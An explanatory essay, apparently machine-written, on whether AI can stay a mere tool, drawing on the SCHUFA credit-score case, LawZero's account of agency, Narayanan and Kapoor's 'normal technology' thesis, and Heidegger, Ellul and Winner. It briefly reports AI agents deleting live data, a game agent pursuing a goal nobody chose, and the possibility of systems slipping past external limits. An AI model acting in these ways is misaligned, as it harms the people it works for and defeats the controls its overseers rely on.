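# Whether advanced AI can remain a mere tool

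## What it means for an AI to be a tool

People who call artificial intelligence "only a tool" usually mean that it does nothing of its own accord and that its user stays in charge. Philosophers of technology were arguing over similar claims long before much AI existed. More recently, some AI researchers have proposed building systems that predict and advise but leave people to act. Whether that could work depends a good deal on which of two meanings "tool" has.

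SCHUFA, a private German company, supplies banks and other firms with credit scores that estimate how likely each consumer is to do something, such as repay a loan. It groups people who share certain characteristics and assumes that each will behave as others in the group did. A lender turned down a woman known in the court papers as OQ after SCHUFA had passed on negative information about her. When she asked to see her data, SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only sent out information and that its clients made the actual decisions, in effect claiming that the score was only a tool.

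The dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, which took a different view in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The German court that referred the case had found that when a consumer asks a bank for a loan, too low a score leads to a refusal "in almost all cases". Relying on that finding, the judges held that when a score plays so large a part, producing it is already a decision about the person and falls under the EU rule against decisions based solely on automated processing. A commentator on Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, observed that this step of the argument rests on a finding of fact. If banks had treated the score as one consideration among many, the same score from the same formula would presumably not have counted as a decision.

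So SCHUFA could be right about how its product works and still be wrong about how people use it. The claim about design is that the system is non-agentic, meaning it answers or predicts without selecting its outputs to bring about an outcome. The claim about use is that the system is advisory, meaning a person judges the output before anyone acts on it. A mere tool is a non-agentic system in advisory use, which is close to what the writer Holden Karnofsky meant by "tool AI" in 2012. An AI can fail to be a mere tool because of either its design or its use.

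Upstart, an American lending marketplace whose AI models estimate the risk of a loan, provides an example of a system that fails only on use. Upstart's *Form 10-Q/A* (2026), a quarterly filing with the US securities regulator, reports that 91% of the loans on its platform in the first half of 2026 were fully automated, with "no human intervention by Upstart". For personal loans, this covers everything from the first request for a rate to the final funding. For car loans and home equity credit lines, it covers the process only up to approval, because in some places a person has to act before the money is paid out. The figure doesn't include refusals or show what staff at the partner banks do. People chose the models and the rules around them, but that is a policy decision, and nobody at Upstart had to review the borrower for about nine in ten of the loans made.

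A chess engine on a laptop is the reverse case, because it has a goal but its user still decides. It picks moves because they lead to a win, so it selects its outputs to bring about an outcome. Yet a player reviewing last night's game can look at the suggested move, decide that she would never find the follow-up at the board, and prefer a duller move.

Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole turned this distinction into a formal model. In the SCHUFA case, the banks had formal authority over every loan, but real authority had largely passed to the score. This makes SCHUFA's system a de facto decision-maker, because its output settled the outcome in practice. One consequence, which the CJEU noted, is that a bank that refuses a loan on the basis of a score generally cannot explain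 the score to the applicant, because it does not have the information.

### Agency comes in degrees

The claim about design is a matter of degree for most AI systems, though for a kitchen scale it is a yes-or-no matter. Researchers at LawZero, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to work on safer kinds of AI, have offered a way to break the question up. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes agency as resting on three components, each a matter of degree.

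The first component of agency is affordances, the range of actions open to a system. A scale has almost none, because it only shows a number. A chess-playing robot has a few more, since it can move the pieces, and a language model connected to the internet has many, from sending emails to running code. The second component is goal-directedness. A system has it if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal, and favors behavior that leads there. The third is intelligence, defined as the efficient acquisition and use of abilities such as learning, memory and reasoning. A system is agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three. LawZero's strategy is to increase intelligence while keeping the other two low.

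Goal-directedness is the hardest of the three to pin down. Fornasiere and colleagues illustrate it with a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. A classifier trained only to fit its probabilities to the cases it has seen has no preference about how things turn out, but it does have one if its developers artificially put double weight on one category. By that test, a lender who trains a credit model to treat missing a default as twice as bad as rejecting a creditworthy applicant has given the model a slight preference. Nobody would call that model an agent, but it is no longer quite a neutral predictor.

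Language models are harder to place, and discussing them requires three terms. A model is the trained part of an AI system. It is a mathematical function fitted to data, and it turns an input into an output. A scaffold is ordinary program code that calls a model repeatedly and connects it to software or the world. Reinforcement learning is training that rewards a system for the results of its outputs or actions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) explains that the rewards can come from people who rate the system's behavior or from a program that stands in for them. The training is in effect a search for the behavior that earns the most reward over time.

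According to LawZero, a model trained only to predict human text has no goal as a predictor. Developers can easily give it one by adding a scaffold or by training it further with reinforcement learning. They may need to do very little, because much of the training text comes from people pursuing aims, and a model that continues a passage about someone pursuing a goal will often produce goal-seeking behavior by imitation. The same model may therefore be part of both a system that only answers questions and an agent, which chooses and carries out actions over several steps in pursuit of a goal. A developer who says "it has no goals" needs to specify whether "it" means the model or the whole product.

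Inferring a system's goals from what its developers rewarded is also risky. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes a well-known experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game. The reward was correct, since the agent got it if and only if it took the coin. During training the coin always lay at the end of the level, and when the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent ran past it to the end of the level anyway. The agent had learned a goal that nobody had chosen. This is part of what people worry about when they speak of an AI with goals "of its own". The phrase can also mean any goal at all, including one that a user typed in a minute ago, and arguments about tool AI often switch between the two meanings.

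*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a different definition, "functional agency", which is based on cause and effect. It concedes that AI researchers set much looser conditions for agency than those applied to human beings. It also repeats an older complaint that many definitions of agency rely on other undefined terms, such as "action" and "goal". The complaint has some force against LawZero's scheme, which relies heavily on "preference", because a classifier's preference is very different from a person's.

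A system's affordances depend partly on what people have connected its output to, including their own habits. Fornasiere and colleagues write that a highly intelligent, goal-directed system with no affordances "cannot affect the world", which is true if it has literally none. But SCHUFA's system has about as few as a system can have, since it only issues a number, and people are still refused loans because of that number. This component of agency seems to depend on both design and use, so an engineer cannot fully settle it in the laboratory.

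### Feenberg's chart

Philosophers have an older argument about technology in general. *What Is Philosophy of Technology?* (Feenberg, 2003) sorts the main positions by two questions, which give four combinations of answers. The first is whether technology is neutral, with means and ends entirely separate, or value-laden, with means that already bring some ends with them. The second is whether people control how technology develops or it is autonomous.

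| | Autonomous | Humanly controlled |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral** | Determinism | Instrumentalism |
| **Value-laden** | Substantivism | Critical theory |

Determinists think that technical advance drives history by serving needs all people share, and that society has to adapt to it. Instrumentalists see technology as a means that people control and can use for any purpose; Feenberg's example is the American slogan that guns don't kill people, people do. Substantivists think that technology carries values of its own, such as efficiency and power, and that adopting it changes a society's way of life, largely whether or not the society wanted that. Feenberg's own position, critical theory, is that technologies do carry values, but that these vary with the design, which people can contest and change democratically.

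Feenberg argues that a device can have values in it even though no physical examination would find them, just as none would find what makes a 1,000-yen note money. Some properties belong to things because of their place in a society. An AI system with no goals is therefore not necessarily neutral, though people easily confuse the two. At SCHUFA, for example, somebody chose which characteristics to compare people by. Fornasiere and colleagues, who want to build a predictor with no preferences, themselves warn that capable but opaque systems can entrench existing biases "under the guise of statistical objectivity".

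The boxes in the table overlap. Feenberg himself says that most substantivists are also determinists, and that they differ from the people in the box above mainly in their pessimism. The line between the columns is not sharp either. Ibo van de Poel's *Three philosophical perspectives on the relation between technology and society* describes a position on which technology and society shape each other and neither determines the other. On that view, a technology may be open to choice early on but very hard to change once institutions and investments have grown up around it. Someone who holds this view would put credit scoring in the right-hand column at first and further left later.

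### Two senses of "autonomous"

In everyday talk about AI, an autonomous system is one that acts without a person directing each step, like a self-driving car. LawZero's researchers use the word this way when they write of "increasingly autonomous AI". In Feenberg's chart, calling technology autonomous means that its development follows a logic of its own. This is "not of course to say that it makes itself", he told the students. People still invent and build it, but if the claim is true, each step follows from the last and they aren't free to decide what comes next.

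The philosophers who made this sense familiar mostly wrote about technology in general rather than particular machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* describes the tradition of Martin Heidegger, Jacques Ellul and others as tending to treat technology as a "black box", a single phenomenon to be studied for its effects on freedom or politics. These philosophers rarely discuss whether a given device has goals.

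A technology can be autonomous in either sense without being autonomous in the other. Suppose a government commissions a fleet of unmanned delivery vehicles, debates it in parliament and could scrap it next year. The vehicles act alone, but people still control the technology. Now suppose every lender has to buy credit scores because its competitors do, and none of them much likes the result but none can stop. Although a score never acts alone, credit scoring would be autonomous in Feenberg's sense because nobody could decide whether it spreads.

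The two senses are easily confused when applied to AI, and they share a history. Van de Poel treats the fear of machines taking over as a subtheme of the idea that technology is an autonomous force, and traces it back to *Frankenstein* and Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. In Butler's story, a country has banned machines for fear that continual improvement would produce a race of them to replace humankind. That fear is about both runaway development and machines with a life of their own. The two still call for different evidence. A record of AI agents working for days without supervision does not show that nobody could have decided against building them. If someone worries that no one can decide whether to adopt a system, assuring them that it only makes predictions does not address that worry.

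### Three questions

Whether AI can remain a mere tool therefore comes down to three questions, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

A credit score can clearly work without goals, but it is uncertain whether a system capable enough to help with scientific research can. LawZero is still developing one without goals, meant to predict the world, as a scientist tries to, rather than change it, as an agent tries to.

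A safe predictor does little good if the people with money and power prefer an AI that acts for them, and Bengio and colleagues observe that the leading AI companies are increasingly focused on building agents. The philosophers' sense of "autonomous" is relevant here because it matters whether anyone is in a position to choose otherwise.

People may in practice stop making a decision even when the system they use has no goals. SCHUFA's credit score had none, and banks chose to use it. Bank staff had every right to overrule it, but banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low.

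## Instrumentalism, the view that AI serves ends people choose

SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions, a defense an instrumentalist would recognize. Swer (2014) notes in *Determining technology* that instrumentalists tend to think of artifacts, self-contained devices that somebody picks up and uses. On this view, values come in only when the device is used.

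Instrumentalism combines three claims: means are neutral between ends, people control whether they adopt a technology and what they do with it, and people therefore remain responsible for the results. This inference bases responsibility on control, but people may also be responsible for results they don't control.

A language model will help a tenant write a complaint and then help her landlord write the eviction notice. Few earlier machines served opposed purposes so readily, so it is easier to argue that a language model is neutral than that a guillotine is. But a tool that anyone can use may still favor some users over others. If a letter that used to take an afternoon now takes a minute, a landlord with four hundred tenants gains more than any one of them does. Most people who now defend AI as a tool could probably drop the claim that it is neutral without weakening their position much,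 since they mainly care about control.

### A human at the helm

Margaryan (2025) argues in *AI is not an agent*, a short essay for the Oxford Internet Institute, that an AI system is something a person uses to reach an outcome they have chosen, with the human "at the helm". She is replying to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who told *The Daily Show* that AI is an agent rather than a tool because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. Margaryan thinks this gets agency wrong, because an agent must act with forethought and intention, and regulate and reflect on its own conduct. She thinks machines can't currently do any of these things.

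Margaryan also objects to calling AI a collaborator. Collaboration takes partners of similar status who can both act intentionally and bear responsibility, and she thinks the word obscures the difference between persons and artifacts. Her historical example is *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, a 1960 essay in which the computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider imagined people setting the goals, forming the hypotheses, choosing the criteria and judging the results, while computers did the routine work. This division of labor is hard to distinguish from a human at the helm. Licklider also admitted that people in the partly automated systems of his own day might be there more to serve the machines than to be served by them. This bothers Margaryan, who applies it to the symbiosis he hoped for, although he was contrasting the two. The problem still affects her view as much as the one she attacks, because people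 can officially set the goals while spending their days on whatever nobody has managed to automate.

Margaryan's definition of agency also doesn't resolve Harari's worry that AI could take power away from people, because a system can do that without meeting her definition. SCHUFA's formula has no forethought and does not reflect, yet it determined who got a loan. Much of her essay is better read as a recommendation that AI *should* stay under human control. She warns against becoming dependent on AI tools and the logic built into them, and she would not need to if she thought the tools were neutral.

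In *An Agent or a Tool?*, published in the journal *Contemporary Aesthetics*, the philosopher David Holtgrave (2025) grants that someone could define agency so that AI has it, but he asks what calling AI an agent adds when a human agent is already involved. For example, if a man burns his hair by drying it with a toaster, "the toaster did it" is a bad explanation.

Holtgrave's main example is a painter who buys a robot that paints to order. The robot handles simple commands well but often produces something unexpected when given complicated ones. The painter learns to give more precise instructions and eventually knows how the robot will carry them out. A visitor who sees the robot at work concludes that it made the picture. The painter, who now uses the robot as she would a brush, says that she made it, and she regards any flaw as her own mistake. Holtgrave concludes that people call a thing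 an agent mostly when they lack the practical knowledge to use it well.

He answers two obvious objections. The first is that nobody fully understands what goes on inside a large AI model, but he replies that photographers don't need to know the physics of a camera to learn what pictures it will take. The second is that the same prompt can give different outputs, but he argues that a person who throws dice intends chance to decide the result, and that the dice are not a second agent.

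This account works well for a painter with one robot and time to practice, but it seems weaker as a general explanation of why people talk about agents. A chess engine's programmers know it better than anyone, yet they can still predict its next move most easily by supposing that it is trying to win. People talk about the engine's goals because of how it selects moves, and more practical knowledge wouldn't change that. The account also risks making the tool view impossible to refute. If every unwanted result counts as a user's mistake, no result could show that a tool was no longer under its user's control.

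### AI as normal technology

The control claim is partly empirical, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the fullest empirical case for it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they call AI "a tool that we can and should remain in control of". By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect very large effects. They reject the idea that technology determines its own course, and they present their view as a description of current AI, a prediction and a prescription.

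*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) bases its case for human control on how technologies spread. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using them, and organizations slowly rearrange themselves around them. Each stage can only go so fast. Electric motors did little for productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because the gains came only when factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. The paper argues that AI's benefits and harms arise when people deploy it, so individuals, firms and governments can intervene at many points, however fast the models improve. As evidence of slow uptake, it reports that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users used one on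 any given day.

Narayanan and Kapoor also separate capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but deny that power has to follow, because institutions can decide what a system has permission to touch. The Ezra Klein Show's October 2026 interview with Narayanan, *Intelligence Isn't Power*, takes its title from this distinction. The controls they propose are mostly familiar from engineering and computer security, such as audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and giving a program only the permissions it needs. They doubt that having a person approve every action would work well, because either the person tends to start approving actions without real review or a less safe competitor wins the business.

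Narayanan and Kapoor defend a looser form of control than advisory use. An agent that works within limits people have set, without anyone judging each output, would meet their standard, but it would not be a mere tool. Their thesis could be right about AI in general without supporting the idea that people will keep making the individual decisions.

They also expect firms to want control for commercial reasons. The Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of the essay, describes how they contrast aviation and self-driving cars with social media. In the first two industries, people can usually tell who caused a crash and the law makes that company pay, so improving safety can also serve profit. Social media companies have rarely faced such clear responsibility for harm. The commercial argument therefore depends on whether harms can be traced and liability is enforced.

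Narayanan updated the case in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote given in July 2026 at a machine learning conference in Seoul. His team tested agents built on models that three leading companies had released over roughly two years, and measured reliability separately from accuracy. An agent that is right 70% of the time might always succeed on the same 70% of tasks, so that a firm can give it those tasks, or it might fail unpredictably on any task, which would make it of little use unattended. The team also checked whether agents coped with small changes in their surroundings, whether they could tell when they had failed, and whether the failures were recoverable. Accuracy rose sharply over the period, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

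He concludes that for now an agent can be only two of three things: general-purpose, automated and used where the stakes are high. Upstart's lending fits this fairly well, since it is automated and matters greatly to borrowers, but its models do only one job. He says companies that rushed to automate with general agents are discovering the drawbacks, such as agents deleting live data.

This is a good explanation of why a firm would keep people in charge today, but it gives less reason to expect that firms always will, because the incentive comes from the agents' unreliability. Narayanan himself hopes that agents will become more reliable and that automation will get easier. As that happens, liability and law would have to supply more of the incentive to keep people in charge.

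The slow spread of AI is also weaker evidence for instrumentalism than it looks, because it gives people time to choose but doesn't show that they used the time or that the choice stays open afterward. Lee Vinsel, who writes about the history of technology, told a meeting of historians in November 2026 that people are adopting generative AI in a way so ordinary that it is boring (Vinsel 2026, *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*). But cars spread in a fairly normal way too, and in many towns it is now hard to live without one.

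Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a person paired with a chess program "can hardly do better than simply deferring to AI". In April 2025 they predicted that few real-world tasks would be like this, because in most of them speed matters little and people with simple tools already perform nearly as well as is possible. The prediction matters because, in any work that does turn out to resemble chess, a person could keep the right to overrule the machine but have no good reason to use it.

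By 2026 Narayanan's emphasis had shifted. The 2025 essay argued that keeping control of AI required neither drastic policy nor technical breakthroughs. In Seoul he discussed AI systems that own companies and hire and fire people, which others treat as a future to prepare for. He called it dystopian even if the systems had good values, and said preventing it would take hard work, policy and politics. The two positions are compatible, because limiting one system is a different problem from getting a whole economy to refuse something profitable. But the second position is much closer to a hope than a forecast, and he calls himself only "cautiously optimistic".

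### Machines that respond, and machines like dogs

The philosopher David Gunkel objects that the instrumental theory was made for things that don't respond, such as hammers. Once people cannot tell a conversation with a machine from one with a human being, he thinks, the view that the machine is a mere instrument may be correct but a poor guide to living with it.

An instrumentalist can reply to Gunkel that people have long talked to their cars and cursed their printers without giving these machines any authority. In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor set aside whether it helps an individual user to picture a system as an intern or a tutor, which they treat as a separate question from what AI is doing to society. Gunkel's point has more force when people use AI for advice, because those who experience a system as a knowledgeable colleague may stop checking what it tells them. If they do, it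 matters very little that the system is really an instrument.

Vacura (2025), in *More than a tool*, sorts tools into five stages by how they mediate between a person and the world. Sticks and hammers extend the body, levers and pulleys redirect its force, and engines add force of their own. At the fourth stage, which includes the industrial robot, designers build a control logic into the machine, but every movement can still be traced to a rule that somebody wrote. Neural networks are the fifth stage, and Vacura gives three reasons why their outputs can't be traced this way. The networks have too many connections for anyone to inspect, nobody can fully reconstruct why a given input led to a given output, and the network produces outputs by an internal logic of its own rather than simply carrying out the user's intention. He allows that such systems are still tools, but only in the sense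 that trained dogs are.

Vacura and Narayanan both use the example of a crane, but for opposite purposes. Narayanan compares the knowledge worker of the future to a crane operator, who stays in control while the machine does the heavy lifting. Vacura places the crane in the third stage because it adds only power. An experienced operator stops noticing the levers and attends to the hook, as if the crane were part of her body. Somebody who gives an AI agent a task and comes back to a finished result has no such feel for each movement, so Vacura is more convincing on this point, and the crane is the wrong comparison.

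Vacura's dog analogy may support instrumentalism more than Vacura intends. Nobody can predict everything a dog will do or explain why it did it, yet people have kept dogs under fairly good control for thousands of years with training, leashes, fences and a rough sense of which dogs to keep away from children. Narayanan and Kapoor argue similarly that many limits on AI's power are, and should be, external to the system. Such limits can work even when the system is opaque, but they might fail if the system is clever enough to find a way around them or if its owner profits from not enforcing them.

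### Responsibility without control

Even if people's control over AI turns out to be patchy, they can still be responsible for what it does, because responsibility doesn't have to rest on control over each result. Holtgrave's dice-thrower chose to throw, even though she cannot choose the number. In many places the law makes a dog's owner pay for a bite, whether or not the owner could have prevented it, because the owner decided to keep a dog. Similarly, a bank that uses a score to decide loan applications can be answerable for every refusal, including those that no one at the bank can explain.

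The responsibility left to the person using the AI is closer to liability than to blame. Most people think it unfair to blame someone for what she could neither foresee nor prevent. A loan officer can be made to answer for a score she cannot examine, but that doesn't mean she decided anything. An instrumentalist who defends only this kind of responsibility still has a rule about who should answer for the outcome but no longer claims that the person produced it.

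Sometimes, though, people keep control of a decision because they are responsible for it. American Medical Association surveys found that about 12% of doctors in 2024 had used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year before. Narayanan and Kapoor say that very few doctors are about to hand over their decisions, citing malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation. Doctors who will have to defend a diagnosis have a reason to keep making it themselves. This reverses the instrumentalist's inference from control to responsibility, and it works only if the person who is liable has the time and knowledge to check.

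### What an instrumentalist should expect to see

If people control AI, a system's authority should depend on what institutions decide. Two hospitals with different rules should give the same diagnostic software different amounts of authority, and when the rules change, practice should change too. In a small example, Upstart's car loan automation stops short of the payout because some places require a person to act. Instrumentalism would be less plausible if authority rose with capability and fell with cost at about the same pace everywhere, whatever the rules. That evidence wouldn't be decisive, since institutions facing the same prices may all freely make the same choice.

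The other prediction, which is harder to explain away, is that authority should return to people when they want it back. A hospital that decides to stop relying on its software should be able to do so at a price it can afford, with staff who can still read the scans. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their thesis might be wrong, and say that if it is, it is more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong. Whenever authority fails to return, an instrumentalist can protect the prediction by saying that people didn't really want it back. A fair test therefore requires cases in which an institution has shown by a vote, a budget or an order that it wants authority over a decision back, and then a check of whether it regained that authority.

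## Substantivism, the view that technical means reshape human ends

Substantivists think that people who live with a technology gradually come to want different things, and that the new wants tend to suit the technology. This matters because a hospital, for example, will take a decision back from its software only if somebody there still wants it back. If they are right, an instrumentalist who finds nobody asking for the old arrangement may be seeing an effect of the technology rather than a free choice.

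### Heidegger on things as a stock held ready

The German philosopher Martin Heidegger, in *The Question Concerning Technology*, begins by agreeing with the instrumentalist that technology is a means to an end and a human activity, which he thinks no one would deny. This definition fits a hydroelectric plant as well as a sawmill. But he distinguishes the correct from the true. A correct statement describes a real feature of its subject, yet it can miss what the subject essentially is. Someone could correctly describe a wedding as a meal and the signing of documents, for example, without saying what makes it a wedding.

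Heidegger tries to get from the correct to the true by asking what a means is. A means brings something about, so he turns to causes, using a silver chalice as his example. Philosophers have traditionally counted four causes of a chalice: the silver, its shape, the rite it is for and the silversmith. Heidegger argues that together they let something appear that was not there before, which he calls revealing. He concludes that technology is a way in which things appear to people, as well as a collection of devices.

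Heidegger's argument relies heavily on the history of Greek words, but his examples are easier to judge. An old windmill turned when the wind blew, but it did not store the wind's energy. A mining company stockpiles coal for when factories need heat, and people come to see the land itself as a deposit. An old wooden bridge joined the banks of the Rhine, whereas the hydroelectric plant turns the river into a supplier of water power.

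Heidegger calls things that show themselves in this way *Bestand*, translated as "standing-reserve", meaning a stock held ready for use. An airliner on the runway is standing-reserve because what counts about it is its readiness to take off. People come close to being standing-reserve too. Heidegger mentions talk of "human resources" and of a clinic's supply of patients. He also describes a forester who walks the same paths as his grandfather but now serves the paper industry's demand for cellulose, whether he knows it or not.

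Heidegger calls this outlook *Gestell*, or "Enframing". It is a way of seeing things, not a machine, and nobody deliberately chose it. He warns that it can drive out every other way of seeing, until people no longer notice that it is one among several. Yet he also says that it is "never a fate that compels", and that somebody who recognizes it can have a freer relation to technology. He therefore does not fit neatly in the "autonomous" column of Feenberg's chart, where people usually put him.

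Hegel defined a machine as an autonomous tool. Heidegger answers that a machine in the standing-reserve is "completely unautonomous", because it has its place only through the ordering that keeps it on call. The danger he describes can therefore arise even with a perfectly obedient machine.

### Ellul on technique

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul made a more sweeping claim in *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954. He uses "technique" to mean any method, in any field, that people have arrived at by reasoning and that is the most efficient known at the time. The term covers filing systems and athletes' training schedules as well as machinery. Ellul is describing a way of deciding, so technique can spread to education, religion or love without any machines.

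Ellul's argument starts with what he calls automatism. Once people can measure which method is most efficient, they adopt it, because no other kind of reason carries weight against efficiency. In a passage that the American political theorist Langdon Winner quotes in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), Ellul describes the person who makes such a choice as "a device for recording effects and results". He adds that a machine could do the same job, to show how little was left of human choice.

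If people choose automatically, they will adopt each improvement wherever it works, and each improvement will make others possible or necessary in neighboring fields. Ellul calls this growth self-augmentation. It comes from small advances by many people, and nobody has to plan the whole. Winner illustrates it with the historian David Landes's account of the industrial revolution. Textile machines and steam engines needed coal and iron, factory cities needed more of both, and moving all these goods required railroads and steamships, which needed still more coal and iron.

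Ellul concludes that technique has become autonomous. If it grows out of its own earlier results and efficiency alone determines its direction, politics and morality can only adjust to it. As Winner stresses, people in Ellul's account still desire, think and decide at every step, and Ellul accepts that technique advances only by meeting social needs. But he claims that these people have already adopted technique's standard of judgment, and that they still talk about happiness, liberty and justice but no longer ask what these would require.

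Ellul's whole argument rests on automatism, which is also its weakest part. "Efficient" has no definite meaning until someone specifies what counts as a result and what counts as an input. A clinic that sees more patients per hour may be less efficient at curing them. Ellul needs to explain why people choose one measure over another, and Winner comes closer to doing so.

### Winner on means that remake ends

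On the ordinary idea of a tool, a person has an end in mind, picks an instrument, uses it and judges the result. Winner thinks this is now the exception. Most people meet a large technical system at only one point, often as consumers of its output. They had no part in setting its goals or choosing its design. He proposes calling what they do "utilization" rather than "use".

Winner's account of how such systems grow begins with the technological imperative, the idea that a technology works only if people rearrange its surroundings to supply what it needs. He observes that hearts became scarce only once surgeons could transplant them. Someone who wants a result and has chosen a means to it must also provide whatever that means requires. Winner compares this to having a child, except that a technology's requirements are more routine and more extensive. People often cannot know these requirements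 in advance, so even a clear-sighted choice may commit a society to investments that it would have tried to avoid.

Reverse adaptation occurs when human ends change to fit the available means. Winner's example is the computer-scored American college entrance test, which could record only what students could show by marking squares with a pencil for four hours. High school seniors spent much of their time practicing for it. An official of the testing organization said teachers were warning that schools would stop valuing writing if the test left it out. This could happen without anyone deciding that writing mattered less.

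Winner finds the same pattern in large organizations. After the Moon landings, NASA proposed a space shuttle, journeys to the planets and colonies on asteroids. He says the underlying argument for each project was that the aerospace "team" must not break up. He often writes as if "the system" wanted such things, but explains that he means an aggregate with people thinking and acting throughout it.

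He uses the term "loss of agency" for what happens when a system becomes too complex for anyone to direct. On August 1, 1914, Kaiser Wilhelm II ordered the German army to mobilize. The plan required 140 trains to move each of the 40 army corps, and as many again to carry each corps' supplies. Later that day the Kaiser heard that Britain might keep France out of the war, so he told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to halt the advance in the west. Moltke replied that it could not be done because the arrangements had taken a year to complete.

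Winner takes the story from the historian Barbara Tuchman and reports her evidence that the army could have halted the plan, so the trains had not made the decision irreversible. The Kaiser kept formal authority over the army but had very little real authority that afternoon. He knew how to start the machinery but not how to stop it, so he had to rely on the man who ran it.

Complexity also gives everyone an excuse. William Calley, an American lieutenant tried for the massacre of civilians at My Lai in Vietnam, argued that he was an insignificant part of the Army's vast machinery. His superiors said they couldn't control everything that happened in the field. "Both proximity and distance count as excuses," Winner writes. Such excuses are a problem for instrumentalists who expect responsibility to stay with people, although a court-martial convicted Calley.

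### Technologies that need a form of authority

Winner made a narrower claim in his 1980 *Daedalus* essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*. He distinguishes technologies that require a particular form of authority from those merely compatible with one. Friedrich Engels had argued in 1872 that cotton mills, railways and ships would need strict obedience even after a workers' revolution, because somebody has to coordinate the work. Supporters of solar power claim only that it suits local democratic control, since people can spread the equipment out and understand it, not that it makes anybody democratic.

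Winner's clearest case of a technology that requires central control is the atom bomb. Any country that has one needs a rigid chain of command over it, whatever its constitution, and a democracy then has to keep that style of command from spreading to the rest of its government. Railroads are a less clear case. The business historian Alfred Chandler found that they required the first administrative hierarchies in American business, but people who favor worker self-management point to Swedish car assembly teams and Yugoslav factories as alternatives. Winner leaves this dispute open in his *Daedalus* essay. He says the evidence shows that large systems are highly compatible with central control, and that whether they require it depends partly on which steps people judge practically necessary.

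The distinction is useful because people who run a system have a strong incentive to describe what suits them as what the system requires, and Moltke did so.

### Three predictions about AI

None of these works is about AI. Thomson (2025) later applies Heidegger's thinking to newer technologies as well as nuclear ones in *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI*. The predictions below also apply earlier ideas to AI, and they draw mostly on Winner because his claims are the easiest to check.

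If substantivism is right, an institution's goals should drift toward what its AI system can measure. To test this, a researcher could compare the stated purpose of a school or hospital before it adopted a system with what it rewards its staff for some years later. Winner's account of the Vietnam War suggests what to look for. In 1966, defense analysts concluded that American bombing had no measurable direct effect on North Vietnam's ability to support the fighting in the South. Intelligence reports had counted the bridges, roads and railroad tracks destroyed without relating them to the enemy's ability and will to continue, which the bombing was supposed to break. Paper forms can cause the same drift, so a fair test would also need to include institutions that kept similar statistics but did not adopt AI.

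Adoption should also force changes around the system that make it more expensive to stop using it. The evidence would be the cost of stopping after one year and after five, including the cost of hiring people who can do the work unaided. Rising costs alone would prove little, since a firm that moves to a new office also finds it expensive to move back. The substantivist has to show that the system's own needs forced changes that nobody wanted for their own sake. The *Daedalus* essay holds that people have by far the most freedom when they first introduce a technology. An instrumentalist, by contrast, expects the institution to be able to take back authority at a price it can afford.

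Substantivism also predicts that refusing the system will come to look irrational. Winner says that once a society relies on electricity, anyone who denies the need for more power plants seems to be acting from "malice, stupidity, or madness". Applied to AI, this means that people who decline to use a system will have to justify themselves, while people who adopt it will not. Colleagues will treat objections about who ought to decide as sentimental, or mistake them for complaints about accuracy. But refusal sometimes is irrational, as when a doctor won't use a test that plainly works. Better evidence for the prediction would come from cases where nobody has shown the system to be better and the person who refuses still carries the burden of proof.

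All three could become true of SCHUFA's credit score, so keeping a system non-agentic does not answer the substantivists. Heidegger would presumably go further. He remarks that the will to master technology grows more urgent as technology threatens to slip from human control, so he might have seen the effort to keep AI a tool as another case of wanting everything to be available for use.

Instrumentalists and substantivists can also draw opposite conclusions from the same contented users. Suppose judges say, before their court adopts a sentencing system, that they will always write out their own reasons, but ten years later they no longer see the point. If they can name something they learned about sentencing in the meantime, they may have just changed their minds, but reverse adaptation is the better explanation if the only change is that the system has no field for reasons. Nobody can tell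 which happened without a record of what the judges wanted at the start.

### Whether technology has one essence

In *From Essentialism to Constructivism*, Feenberg accepts much of substantivism. He agrees that people who keep choosing machines over every alternative make many other choices without noticing. But he accuses Heidegger of essentialism, which here means explaining a varied history by a single abstract essence. He says Heidegger's argument is so general that it "literally cannot discriminate between electricity and atom bombs", because Heidegger sees both as expressions of the same Enframing.

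Feenberg also asks whether Enframing is an attitude or a feature of how engineers design devices. If it is an attitude, people could free themselves by thinking differently, without changing any dams or power plants. He believes a generation of environmental action has refuted this. If it is a feature of design, Heidegger should be able to describe a better design, but he offers no criteria for one.

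In an earlier exchange, Iain Thomson defended Heidegger by separating his general account of how things show themselves from his judgments about particular technologies. Thomson admitted that some of those judgments were flawed. Feenberg replied in *The Ontic and the Ontological in Heidegger's Philosophy of Technology* that the flawed judgments follow from the general account. On the question of AI, Feenberg seems to have the stronger argument. Somebody choosing between a system that only predicts and an agent with access to a bank account needs to know whether the difference matters, but Heidegger's account describes both as ways of keeping things available for use. A defender can fairly say that Heidegger never meant to help anyone choose between machines, but that concedes that his account can't help with this choice.

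The charge fits Ellul fairly well, since he treats technique as the same phenomenon in every modern society, whatever its politics. It hardly applies to Winner, who puts the bomb and the solar panel at opposite ends of a scale. Feenberg's own critical theory depends on such differences.

### Whether anything could refute it

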